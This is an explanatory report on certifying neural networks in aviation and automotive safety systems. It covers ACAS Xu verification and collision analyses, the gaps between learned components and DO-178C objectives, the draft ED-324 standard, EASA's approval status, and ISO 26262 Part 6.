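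**Comparing networks on the road** can help detect failures. Salay and colleagues suggest running several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement as a sign of possible failure. Jordan cites earlier research which found that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each one makes an error. Summers and Dinneen's results fit this well, with 10% errors and 10.7% disagreement. Zhuang and colleagues' ImageNet networks fit it poorly, with about 23% errors and 15% disagreement, so many of their mistakes must have been shared. Networks that make the same mistake don't disagree, so this method misses it, just as a second model used as a judge misses mistakes it shares.

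**A regression requirement** makes the developer compare the old and new networks person by person instead of by their totals. An invented example is:

- **RR-1.** The retrained detector shall find every pedestrian in the regression set whom the approved detector found.

A tester can check RR-1 automatically, and it would have caught the two people that network A found and network D missed. It is also strict, because a new detector that finds 99.9% of people could newly miss up to 100 of the 100,000, and each miss would violate the requirement. The developer would then be tempted to add those images to the training set. After that, passing the test would show only that the detector had learned them. RR-1 therefore needs images that the training team never sees, and new ones after each failed attempt.

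## Why could the ACAS Xu networks be checked against a full specification?

Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to copy a table that already contained an answer for every situation on a grid, and each network has only five inputs. A developer who retrains one of them can compare the new version with the same table, which nobody can do for a pedestrian detector. Matching the table doesn't show that the aircraft avoids collisions, and researchers have found encounters in which the networks steer it into a collision.

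### The table and its compression

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part that issues turn advisories. Every second it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no action needed), or a turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second.

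The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers divided these into steps, which gave a grid of 120 million situations. For each one they computed a score for every advisory, using an optimisation method that weighs the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. An invented requirement for the software could therefore be very short:

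- **HLR-30.** The software shall issue the advisory that has the best score at the nearest grid point of the table.

The lookup table needed too much memory. The full computation produced hundreds of gigabytes, and a table reduced by a factor of 180 still needed more than 2 GB. Modern hardware can hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues estimated that older avionics could handle less than 120 MB. They first tried decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no comparisons, but trees of up to 100 MB gave the wrong advisory at more than 6% of the grid points. A neural network needed 2.4 MB and gave the wrong advisory at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million.

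That network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time steps and five previous advisories. This left five inputs per network and made the system slightly faster than the table.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove ten properties of an early set of these 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The third property says that the system must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In full, it applies when:

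- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away,
- its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians, where π is exactly head-on,
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score. The solver tries to find a counterexample:

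1. It represents each neuron by two numbers, a weighted sum and an output, linked by the rule that the output is max(0, sum).
2. It adds the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the property, here that "clear of conflict" has the best score.
3. It searches for numbers that satisfy all the linear equations and limits, using the simplex method, a standard technique for such problems. It lets some neurons break the max rule for a while and repairs them one at a time.
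4. If a neuron needs repairing five times, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and solves each separately.

A set of numbers that satisfies everything is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

The cockpit warning network shows why splitting helps. In the "forgotten gear" case, with inputs that may be wrong by up to 0.1, the weighted sum lies between 2.6 and 3.4. Bounding p and q separately showed only that the output is at least 0.2, but it must be above 0.5 for the warning to stay on. Splitting on q gives two cases. If q is off, the output is p, which is at least 0.6. If q is on, the output is (sum − 2) − (sum − 3), which is always 1. The output is above 0.5 in both cases, so the proof succeeds.

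With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, but each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the rest. The results were mixed all the same:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Holds for 41; the solver ran out of time on 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
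| 3. No "clear of conflict" for an intruder approaching head-on | 42 | Holds for all | 7.8 hours |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| 8. After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

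*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* says Reluplex proved ten properties, but only six held for every network tested. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the researchers then decided the behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement was at fault. In the counterexample to property 8, the network genuinely disagreed with the table.

Solvers have become much faster since. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) compared several solvers on one processor core. For property 3 on one network, Reluplex took 231 seconds, the later solver Marabou took 40, and the fastest method took 9. ACAS Xu is now a standard benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had originally taken days or never finished. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition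 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), most of the times listed for individual ACAS Xu problems are under a minute.

Faster proofs of these properties still leave most of the table unchecked. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of a network's input space by volume. It also covers intruder headings on only one side of head-on. Angles run from −π to π, so an intruder heading one degree to the other side has a value near −π and falls outside the property.

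The situation it describes also leaves too little time for a turn to matter. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time even a strong turn moves an aircraft little more than 20 feet sideways. Proving that the network advises a turn there is still a valid check on its logic.

### Combining the network with the table

A network can be required to agree with the table everywhere, which is a much stronger demand than ten properties. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, met it by keeping a small part of the table on board. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes their method:

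1. Divide the input space into boxes whose edges lie on the table's grid values.
2. For each box, use a verification tool to work out every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Compare these advisories with the table's. If they are consistent, the network can be trusted in that box.
4. If they are not, or if the tool can't decide, store the table's entries for that box.
5. In flight, look in the store first. If the current situation falls in a stored box, use the table's answer, and otherwise run the network.

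A fast tool that calculates approximate bounds checked the boxes first, and exact solvers, including Reluplex, checked those it left undecided. A box that stays undecided only requires some extra memory, so the method works even if some proofs fail.

The study covered a small part of the problem, with aircraft at the same altitude flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. The two best network designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. If those are shares of boxes, the stores held the remaining boxes, roughly 14,000 and 13,000. The stores took up only 162 kB and 39 kB.

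*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) applied the same idea to two simplified open-source systems. HCAS gives turn advisories, with both aircraft fixed at 200 feet per second, and VCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend. The check was simpler too. Instead of proving anything about boxes, the researchers ran the networks on every grid point and stored the ones they got wrong:

| | Damour and colleagues | HCAS | VCAS |
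|---|---|---|---|
| What was checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million grid points | 36.5 million grid points |
| Agreement of the networks with the table | 95.4% and 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the store | 162 kB and 39 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Networks and store together | – | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X needs, but that table belongs to a far larger system. HCAS and VCAS only have to return an advisory, so a plain list could use one byte per grid point. It would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the networks and stores that replace it. The researchers estimate that a more compact store could bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, but nine advisories fit in half a byte, which would reduce the plain list to 17 MiB.

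The saving therefore has to come at full scale. A single part of the real ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 for an HCAS network. The researchers say a production version would be considerably larger than theirs and present their work as a demonstration of the method.

Their networks also learned only which advisory is best, not the scores. This makes no difference at the grid points. But the system that Julian and colleagues describe averages the scores over several possible situations when the sensors are uncertain, and combines the scores for each intruder when there are several. A network that reproduces only the best advisory can't do either in the same way.

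### Proof over a box and checks at grid points

Checking a network at grid points does not show how it behaves between them. Suppose a network with two neurons must advise a turn for every x from 0 to 1. It computes g(x) = 1 − 3·max(0, x) + 6·max(0, x − 0.5) and advises a turn when g is positive. At the grid points x = 0 and x = 1, g is 1, so both checks pass. At x = 0.5, g is −0.5 and the network does not advise a turn. An attempt to prove the requirement over the whole interval would fail and reveal the problem.

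HCAS and VCAS avoid this by rounding each measured situation to the nearest grid point before consulting the store or the network, so the network never receives an input that the researchers haven't checked. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had proposed rounding inputs for ACAS Xu and reported acceptable accuracy.

Rounding also introduces error. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the system can treat an intruder 56,000 feet away as if it were 4,400 feet to one side of its true position. This probably matters little at long range, and according to Julian and colleagues the original table also used the nearest grid point. But the claim of 100% correct outputs applies to the rounded situation, not the actual one.

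Proofs over boxes have a different weakness. They usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but rounding in the aircraft's computer can swap two advisories whose scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for errors caused by rounding in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They found inputs that broke robustness claims from a supposedly exact verifier, and built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. A deliberate search doesn't show that such errors are common, but it does show that these proofs don't strictly apply to the program in the aircraft.

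Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic, which adds a second source of error. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a sound result. Solvers with exact arithmetic timed out on nearly all of the team's simple test problems.

Checking every grid point avoids the issue, as long as the check runs the embedded program on the flight processor. It also works for a network of any size or type, because it doesn't require analyzing the network's layers.

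### Collisions in a closed loop

Each of these checks concerns one answer to one situation. In flight, the aircraft turns, which changes the situation, and a second later the system gives another answer. Engineers call this a closed loop. In slides on ACAS Xu, Pagetti (2023), one of Damour's co-authors, defines the intended function as keeping the intruder out of a protected zone around the aircraft. Whether the system does this depends on the whole sequence of answers.

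Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They made the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each, second by second, to find which earlier situations could have led there. If they could trace a collision back to a situation where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the system was unsafe.

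The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the cases on the original networks, without any rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but doesn't get clear in time. It may be that no advisory could have prevented that collision. The networks are more clearly at fault in another case, where the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it and they turn it back into that path.

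They did prove one version safe, with rounded inputs and an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 knots or more), a speed few unmanned aircraft reach. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision.

Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for this search. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, there was about one collision in every 14 batches of that size. In none of the simulated collisions did the aircraft guided by the networks fly faster than 452 feet per second, although the search had found a collision at 964 feet per second.

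Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so their results don't show whether the networks or the table caused the collisions. But the table also allows collisions. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, Julian and colleagues recorded 1,472 near mid-air collisions with the table and 1,451 with the final networks, a difference that may be chance. A hybrid that copied the table perfectly would therefore have collisions too.

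Designers accept this because they judge such a system by how much it reduces collisions overall. That is a sensible measure for a last-resort warning, but an average can hide encounters like the one from behind, where the system causes a collision.

Closed-loop proofs exist for narrower cases. Julian and Kochenderfer, who introduced HCAS and VCAS, proved them safe under stated assumptions in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Bak and Tran report that the HCAS analysis took 227 hours of processor time at one fixed pair of speeds. Their own method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in 61 seconds. The collisions appeared when they let the speeds vary.

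### Which other functions could be checked this way?

ACAS Xu depended on several conditions at once:

- A reference gives the right output for every input, and it existed before anyone trained a network.
- The inputs are few. With ten values per input, 5 inputs give 100,000 combinations, which a computer can check in a moment. With 14 inputs there are 10¹⁴, and at a million checks a second that takes three years.
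- Instruments measure the inputs directly, and each has a known range, so the software can tell which box or grid point it is in.
- The function still works when the software rounds its inputs.
- There is independent evidence that the reference itself is good enough, such as simulated encounters and flight tests.

There also has to be a reason not to install the reference itself. For ACAS Xu the reason was memory, and for the Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude it was computing time. The Collins network also meets the most important condition, because the algorithm it replaces serves as the reference. Whether all of its inputs could be checked depends on how many there are. Damour and colleagues describe replacing lookup tables with networks as a growing trend in control and navigation systems, and these networks are the most promising candidates for checking against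 a full specification. An engine controller's correction map for a pressure sensor would meet every other condition, but it is so small that nobody needs a network to compress it.

*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* bases a certification argument for ACAS Xu on the draft aviation standard for machine learning. The part of such an argument that relies on the networks matching a table can't be used for the helicopter weight estimator, which has no such table.

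The pedestrian detector meets almost none of the conditions. Its developer could store the right answers for photographs the network got wrong and check them before using the network, but this would correct mistakes only on those photographs, because a camera will almost never take exactly the same photograph twice.

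## Which DO-178C objectives cannot be met as written?

For a network such as the pedestrian detector, developers cannot meet two of the objectives that apply at Levels A to C. They cannot trace the low-level requirements to the high-level ones, and they cannot identify the low-level requirements that have no such trace. Developers can meet the other objectives, but they must reinterpret some of them, and meeting some, such as structural coverage, shows nothing about what the network learned.

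### Verdicts by objective

DO-178C lists its development objectives in Table A-2 of its annex and 43 verification objectives in Tables A-3 to A-7. The verdicts below are for a frozen image-recognition network and assume that the trained model serves as the low-level requirements, as Dmitriev and colleagues propose. A "new reading" means that the developer counts a set of images as a requirement, a score as compliance, or a test result as a review. The table leaves out objectives that a network doesn't affect, such as keeping software components of different levels apart.

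| Table | Objective | Levels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-2 | High-level requirements are developed | A–D | Met only under a new reading |
| A-2 | Derived high-level requirements go to the safety assessors | A–D | Met unchanged |
| A-2 | Low-level requirements are developed | A–C | Met only under a new reading |
| A-2 | Derived low-level requirements go to the safety assessors | A–C | Cannot be met |
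| A-2 | Executable code is produced and loaded | A–D | Met unchanged |
| A-3 | High-level requirements comply with and trace to system requirements | A–D | Met unchanged |
| A-3 | High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | A–D | Met only under a new reading |
| A-3 | High-level requirements are verifiable | A–C | Met only under a new reading |
| A-4 | Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones and are accurate and consistent | A–C | Met only under a new reading |
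| A-4 | Low-level requirements are verifiable | A–B | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
| A-4 | Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | A–C | Cannot be met |
| A-5 | Source code complies with and traces to low-level requirements | A–C | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
| A-5 | Parameter data file is correct and complete (if the weights count as data) | A–D | Met only under a new reading |
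| A-5 | Verification of that file is achieved | A–C | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
| A-6 | Executable code complies with high-level requirements and is robust | A–D | Met only under a new reading |
| A-6 | Executable code complies with low-level requirements and is robust | A–C | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
| A-6 | Executable code is compatible with the target computer | A–D | Met unchanged |
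| A-7 | Test results are correct and discrepancies explained | A–C | Met only under a new reading |
| A-7 | Tests cover the high-level requirements | A–D | Met only under a new reading |
| A-7 | Tests cover the low-level requirements | A–C | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
| A-7 | Statement coverage | A–C | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
| A-7 | Decision coverage | A–B | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
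| A-7 | MC/DC | A | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
| A-7 | Coverage of the data and control links between components | A–C | Met unchanged |

The two objectives that cannot be met are linked. If a developer declared every weight a derived requirement, no weight would need a trace, but HLR-20 would have no low-level requirements beneath it.

Dmitriev and colleagues also consider it impossible to show that tests cover the low-level requirements, because nobody can match a test to a part of the model. This is true if a test has to reflect the purpose of a group of weights. But a low-level requirement such as LLR-41 is only a formula, so any input with a calculated result tests it. A tool could generate such tests for every neuron and meet the objective, but they would show only that the software multiplies and adds correctly.

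EASA's guidance supports the harsher verdicts. In a study of a Level C system, Dmitriev and colleagues compared each DO-178C objective with the 2023 edition and found no equivalent for identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements, covering them with tests, or measuring structural coverage. EASA's objectives concern data, training and performance instead.

The objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance can still be met at every level, because they don't depend on how a program works. But the developer must explain in the plans how to handle the traceability and coverage problems, which DO-178C doesn't address. Configuration management also needs different tools, because Git, the usual version-control system, works poorly with large collections of images. For the sign classifier, the team stored the images on a server and used Git to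 track small text files that point to them.

### How the published gap analyses differ

Industry groups had described most of these problems before anyone went through the objectives one by one. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative, published its *Final Report AFE 87 – Machine Learning* in 2020, and EUROCAE and SAE published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (ER-022/AIR6988) in 2021. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both reports concluded that traditional development assurance alone does not give adequate confidence in a learned system.

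The *Statement of Concerns* covers standards for whole systems and hardware as well as DO-178C. Its concerns include gaps in the training data, unexpected behaviour that conventional verification may not detect, and the difficulty of connecting a component whose performance is statistical to systems that expect exact behaviour. The FAA and EASA have endorsed its concerns and those of AFE 87.

DEEL, a research programme based in Toulouse, published the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* in the same year. It draws on rail and road vehicles as well as aviation. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, it analyses the challenges in detail but proposes no solutions. They say the *Statement of Concerns* discusses possible remedies but gives no detail on specific objectives.

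Dmitriev and colleagues reach the most optimistic conclusion, that developers can meet every applicable objective at Level D with standard methods. This doesn't contradict the industry reports, which are about whether the old methods give enough confidence, because a system could satisfy every objective and still not deserve much confidence.

### The Level D argument

Thirteen of the objectives in Tables A-2 to A-7 apply at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues set aside the one on separating components of different levels, because their system doesn't mix levels, and the one on parameter data, because they don't class the weights as data. None of the remaining eleven concerns low-level requirements, so the missing trace doesn't matter at this level. They reach the same conclusion for DO-254, the standard for airborne hardware.

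The argument is correct as a reading of the standard. Level D requires a developer to show very little about the inside of any program, so a network's unreadability is not an obstacle. But whether the argument gives a safe result depends on five of the eleven objectives, which need a new interpretation: developing the high-level requirements, checking their accuracy, showing compliance, showing robustness, and covering the requirements with tests.

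In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied the argument to an early version of their hypothetical runway sign classifier. In that version, a neural network finds the signs and conventional software reads the text. At Level D the system only helps a pilot who can still see the signs. One requirement is that the network's average precision exceed 95%.

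The team generated 500 labelled images in a flight simulator and used 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images combined. Reviewers checked the requirements and the training images, and sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they covered. The team left three of the eleven objectives out of the study because conventional methods are enough to meet them.

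The score is weaker evidence than it seems. The team's "precision" is really recall, so it doesn't fall when the network detects a sign that isn't there. The network also did worse on the test images at first. The team examined the failures, corrected the data, added training images and retested until the network passed. A success rate above 99% on about 200 test images would comfortably support a 95% requirement if the team hadn't used those images to guide training.

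The robustness tests included images with poor lighting or visibility, and images of other objects with text on them. For a sign in poor visibility, the network passed if it found the sign or reported nothing. A network that never reported anything would therefore pass every robustness test, though it would fail the normal tests. This rule is reasonable for a system that only assists the pilot, because a pilot who gets no report is no worse off than one without the system.

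The Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude is a better test of the argument, because a regulator was involved. Collins chose the function for its low criticality, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA deals with new certification questions through "issue papers", in which it and an applicant settle how the applicant will show compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a document covering:

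- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD,
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure,
- test results showing that the network meets its requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA approved the issue paper, which applies to several of the agency's standards for aircraft equipment. The paper settles the method of showing compliance. Product approval is a separate step.

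This outcome supports only part of the Level D argument. The FAA accepted a neural network within the existing certification framework, as Dmitriev and colleagues had hoped. But it also required evidence about the data and training that DO-178C doesn't mention, even though the function was minor and a conventional algorithm could supply the right answers. A sign classifier has no such algorithm, so a regulator would have reason to require more.

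### Level C with two networks

The sign classifier reaches Level C if it can warn the crew or brake the aircraft, for example when the aircraft crosses a holding position without permission. The low-level requirements then count. Dmitriev and colleagues had listed neuron coverage among the possible remedies at higher levels, but by the time of their Level C study they had concluded that no relevant coverage measure existed. They changed the system's design instead:

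1. Two different networks, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, look for signs in the camera images.
2. The networks learn from images made in different flight simulators. Different people develop them, in different programming languages.
3. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares their answers. It passes on the first network's answer if both give the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough.
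4. If they disagree, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

The team argues that a single faulty network can no longer mislead the crew, so each network needs only Level D even though the system is Level C. They reviewed 23 objectives from DO-178C and its supplement on models. They met 14 directly and covered another four by testing the trained models instead of the final code. They report using the two-network design to justify the other five, but their table does so for only four. These are identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements, covering them with tests, and statement coverage. They left the fifth, on data and control links between components, out of the study.

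The two-network design therefore gives the developer a reason to skip the difficult objectives rather than a way to meet them, and that reason depends on how well the monitor works. The team set the monitor's overlap (IoU) threshold at 0.32 so that the system would give a valid output more than 95% of the time. At that threshold, two boxes of equal size still count as agreeing when one is shifted sideways by half its width. The Level D tests had required an overlap of more than 50% with the correct box. The study doesn't report how often both networks agree on a wrong answer.

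The most important figure is how often both networks misread the same sign. Suppose each network misreads 1% of signs. If their errors are independent, both misread one sign in 10,000. If a tenth of one network's errors also occur in the other, both misread one in 1,000. The networks use different simulators, but they share a camera, the same three airports and the same list of weather conditions, so a condition missing from that list is missing from both datasets.

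The monitor also protects only against needless braking. If the networks disagree about a holding-position sign, the monitor suppresses the output, so the crew gets no warning even if the sign is there. If both networks miss the sign, the monitor has nothing to compare.

An ordinary requirements review could have found another problem. The Level C study reuses the Level D requirements unchanged, including one to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, but the data requirements cover only distances of 10 to 16 metres. The researchers had chosen the Level D figures arbitrarily, so the mismatch may matter little in a demonstration. In a real project, the objectives for high-level requirements are meant to catch such inconsistencies, and finding this one requires no understanding of the network.

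Regulators may not accept the reduction to Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a learned component a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. A pair of different networks with a monitor is a stronger case for a lower level, but a developer would still have to persuade EASA that the networks fail independently.

### The new standard for learned components

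The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE has been working since 2019 on a standard that would replace such improvised arguments. Its draft, ED-324 / ARP6983, leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer above it. The unit of assurance in this layer is the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run.

Under the draft, developers write requirements for the constituent, manage its data, design and train the model, and verify the result against the requirements. They then implement the trained model as ordinary software under DO-178C or as hardware under DO-254. The programmers receive a finished model, as in the scheme of Dmitriev and colleagues. Evidence about the data, the training and the model's measured performance replaces the missing trace.

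The first issue of the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen in service, and only up to Level C. SAE International and EUROCAE explain the Level C limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. The limit also means the standard doesn't have to address decision coverage and MC/DC, which DO-178C requires only above Level C.

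The FAA has criticised the draft for focusing on how developers build a model instead of evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of each system and to show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics are precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

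This objection is surprising because DO-178C itself relies on a rigorous process. For ordinary software, however, that process produces requirements, code and links between them that a reviewer can inspect. Training produces weights that reviewers cannot interpret, so measuring the finished network matters more. SAE International and EUROCAE reject the idea that their approach neglects performance, and describe it as "performance-based". The two sides may therefore disagree more about how much credit to give a good process than about whether to measure the network.

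EASA's main worry is timing, because it needs the standard for its own AI rules. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and in August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document with supporting information is due in June 2027.

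### Has EASA approved a learned component?

Since April 2022, EASA has been able to handle applications under a special condition, a rule for features that the existing requirements don't cover. The condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), refers applicants to the agency's guidance on machine learning.

The most advanced public candidate was a Level C camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft. The aviation news service AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that certification was expected by the end of the year. In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected systems that warn of runway overruns to come first, followed by traffic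 detection.

As far as is known, EASA has not announced an approval since then, though it could have granted one without publicity. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, describes demonstrations and proposed rules but no approved product. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and was still preparing its responses to the public comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's newest guidance, from June 2026, also covers more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The first issue of ED-324 won't cover reinforcement learning.

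## Which ISO 26262 requirements cannot be met as written?

Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires software units to be readable, but the trained weights of a network such as the pedestrian detector cannot be made readable, and reviewers cannot inspect them as they inspect code. Developers also cannot show that the detector fully meets HLR-20, because it will miss some pedestrians in any large test set. Part 6 is otherwise more flexible than DO-178C. A developer who can't use a recommended method may use another and justify the choice, so being unable to follow the standard as written is often less of an obstacle than it is in aviation.

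### Methods and goals

Most of Part 6 pairs a requirement with a table of methods. For each ASIL, the table marks a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. For example, at ASIL C the only highly recommended error-handling method is graceful degradation, where the software prioritizes its most important functions. At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, such as two different programs that do the same job.

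Developers choose a combination of methods to suit the ASIL. They may include methods that the table doesn't list, but must explain why their choice fulfils the requirement. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar rule for the documents that the standard calls work products. A company must either supply each one or argue that it isn't necessary.

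MC/DC is an objective that every developer of Level A aviation software must meet under DO-178C, but ISO 26262 Part 6 lists it as one of three coverage methods. Under Part 6, a team that finds its coverage insufficient can either add tests or give a rationale.

Developers can replace the standard's methods but must still meet the goals those methods serve. The design principles for software units include rules such as initialising every variable, and their goals include simplicity, readability and comprehensibility. A developer could replace the rule about variables, but the replacement would still have to make the unit comprehensible, and nobody knows how to do that for a neural network with millions of weights.

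### How many methods still apply?

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to single units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assessed whether each of the 34 works unchanged for a learned component, needs adapting, or doesn't apply. About 40%, or roughly 14, didn't apply. One is the rule against using a variable name twice, which has no counterpart in a trained model. Many highly recommended techniques carried over unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs.

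They suggested that the standard state the intent of each technique instead of its details. For example, the rule about variable names could become a requirement to use "accepted clarity increasing techniques". This would also help programmers who use less common kinds of programming language, but it wouldn't help with weights until engineers had a technique for making them clear.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods. The difference of eight equals the number of coding guidelines, which the first count apparently left out. They also calculated how much of the standard survives when engineers lack a specification or can't interpret the implementation. For each ASIL a, the score is:

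S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all the verification methods or all the testing methods. R is 2 if Part 6 highly recommends method m at that ASIL, 1 if it recommends the method, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they can't. The final score is the average over the four ASILs.

The four error-handling methods illustrate the formula, though they are not part of the published scores. At ASIL D their weights are 1, 2, 2 and 1. If a developer could use all of them except independent parallel redundancy, the score would be 4/6 (0.67) at ASIL D and 4/5 (0.80) at ASIL C. It would be 1 at ASIL A and B, where the standard makes no recommendation about redundancy. The average across the four levels is 0.87.

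The published scores are:

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The second row fits the ACAS Xu networks, which had a complete reference table but unreadable weights. Neither row covers the pedestrian detector, which has unreadable weights and no complete reference. A second problem can't make more methods usable, so the detector's scores would be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

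The scores look more exact than they are. Salay and Czarnecki judged whether developers could still use each method but don't list those judgments, so readers can't check them individually. The scores also rely on the convention that a highly recommended method counts exactly twice as much as a recommended one.

The scores also measure whether developers can apply a method, not whether it would reveal anything. The testing tables contain 26 methods. If the ASIL D score of 0.97 is based on those, it must count branch coverage and MC/DC as usable, because Part 6 highly recommends both at that level and leaving out just those two would reduce the score to 0.92 or less. Yet covering the inference code reveals almost nothing about what a network learned.

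Both analyses assume that engineers use machine learning only inside single units and connect the units with ordinary software. If one network steered the car directly from camera images, the methods for software architecture would have little to apply to. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging such designs, partly because retraining can rearrange any parts identified inside the network.

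### Verdicts by clause

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the 2011 edition of Part 6 clause by clause. The table adds the corresponding places in the 2018 edition. The verdicts in the table are based on treating the detector's frozen network as one software unit, and their categories are the same as in the DO-178C comparison.

| Requirement or method | 2011 edition | 2018 edition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
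| Coding guidelines | Clause 5, Table 1 | Clause 5, Table 1 | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |
| Software safety requirements | Clause 6 | Clause 6 | Met only under a new reading |
| Error detection and handling | Clause 7, Tables 4 and 5 | Clause 7 | Met unchanged |
| Design principles for units | Clause 8, Table 8 | Clause 8, Table 6 | Met for the inference code |
| Readable and comprehensible units | Clause 8 | Clause 8 | Cannot be met for the weights |
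| Walk-through and inspection | Clause 8, Table 9 | Clause 9, Table 7 | Cannot be met for the weights |
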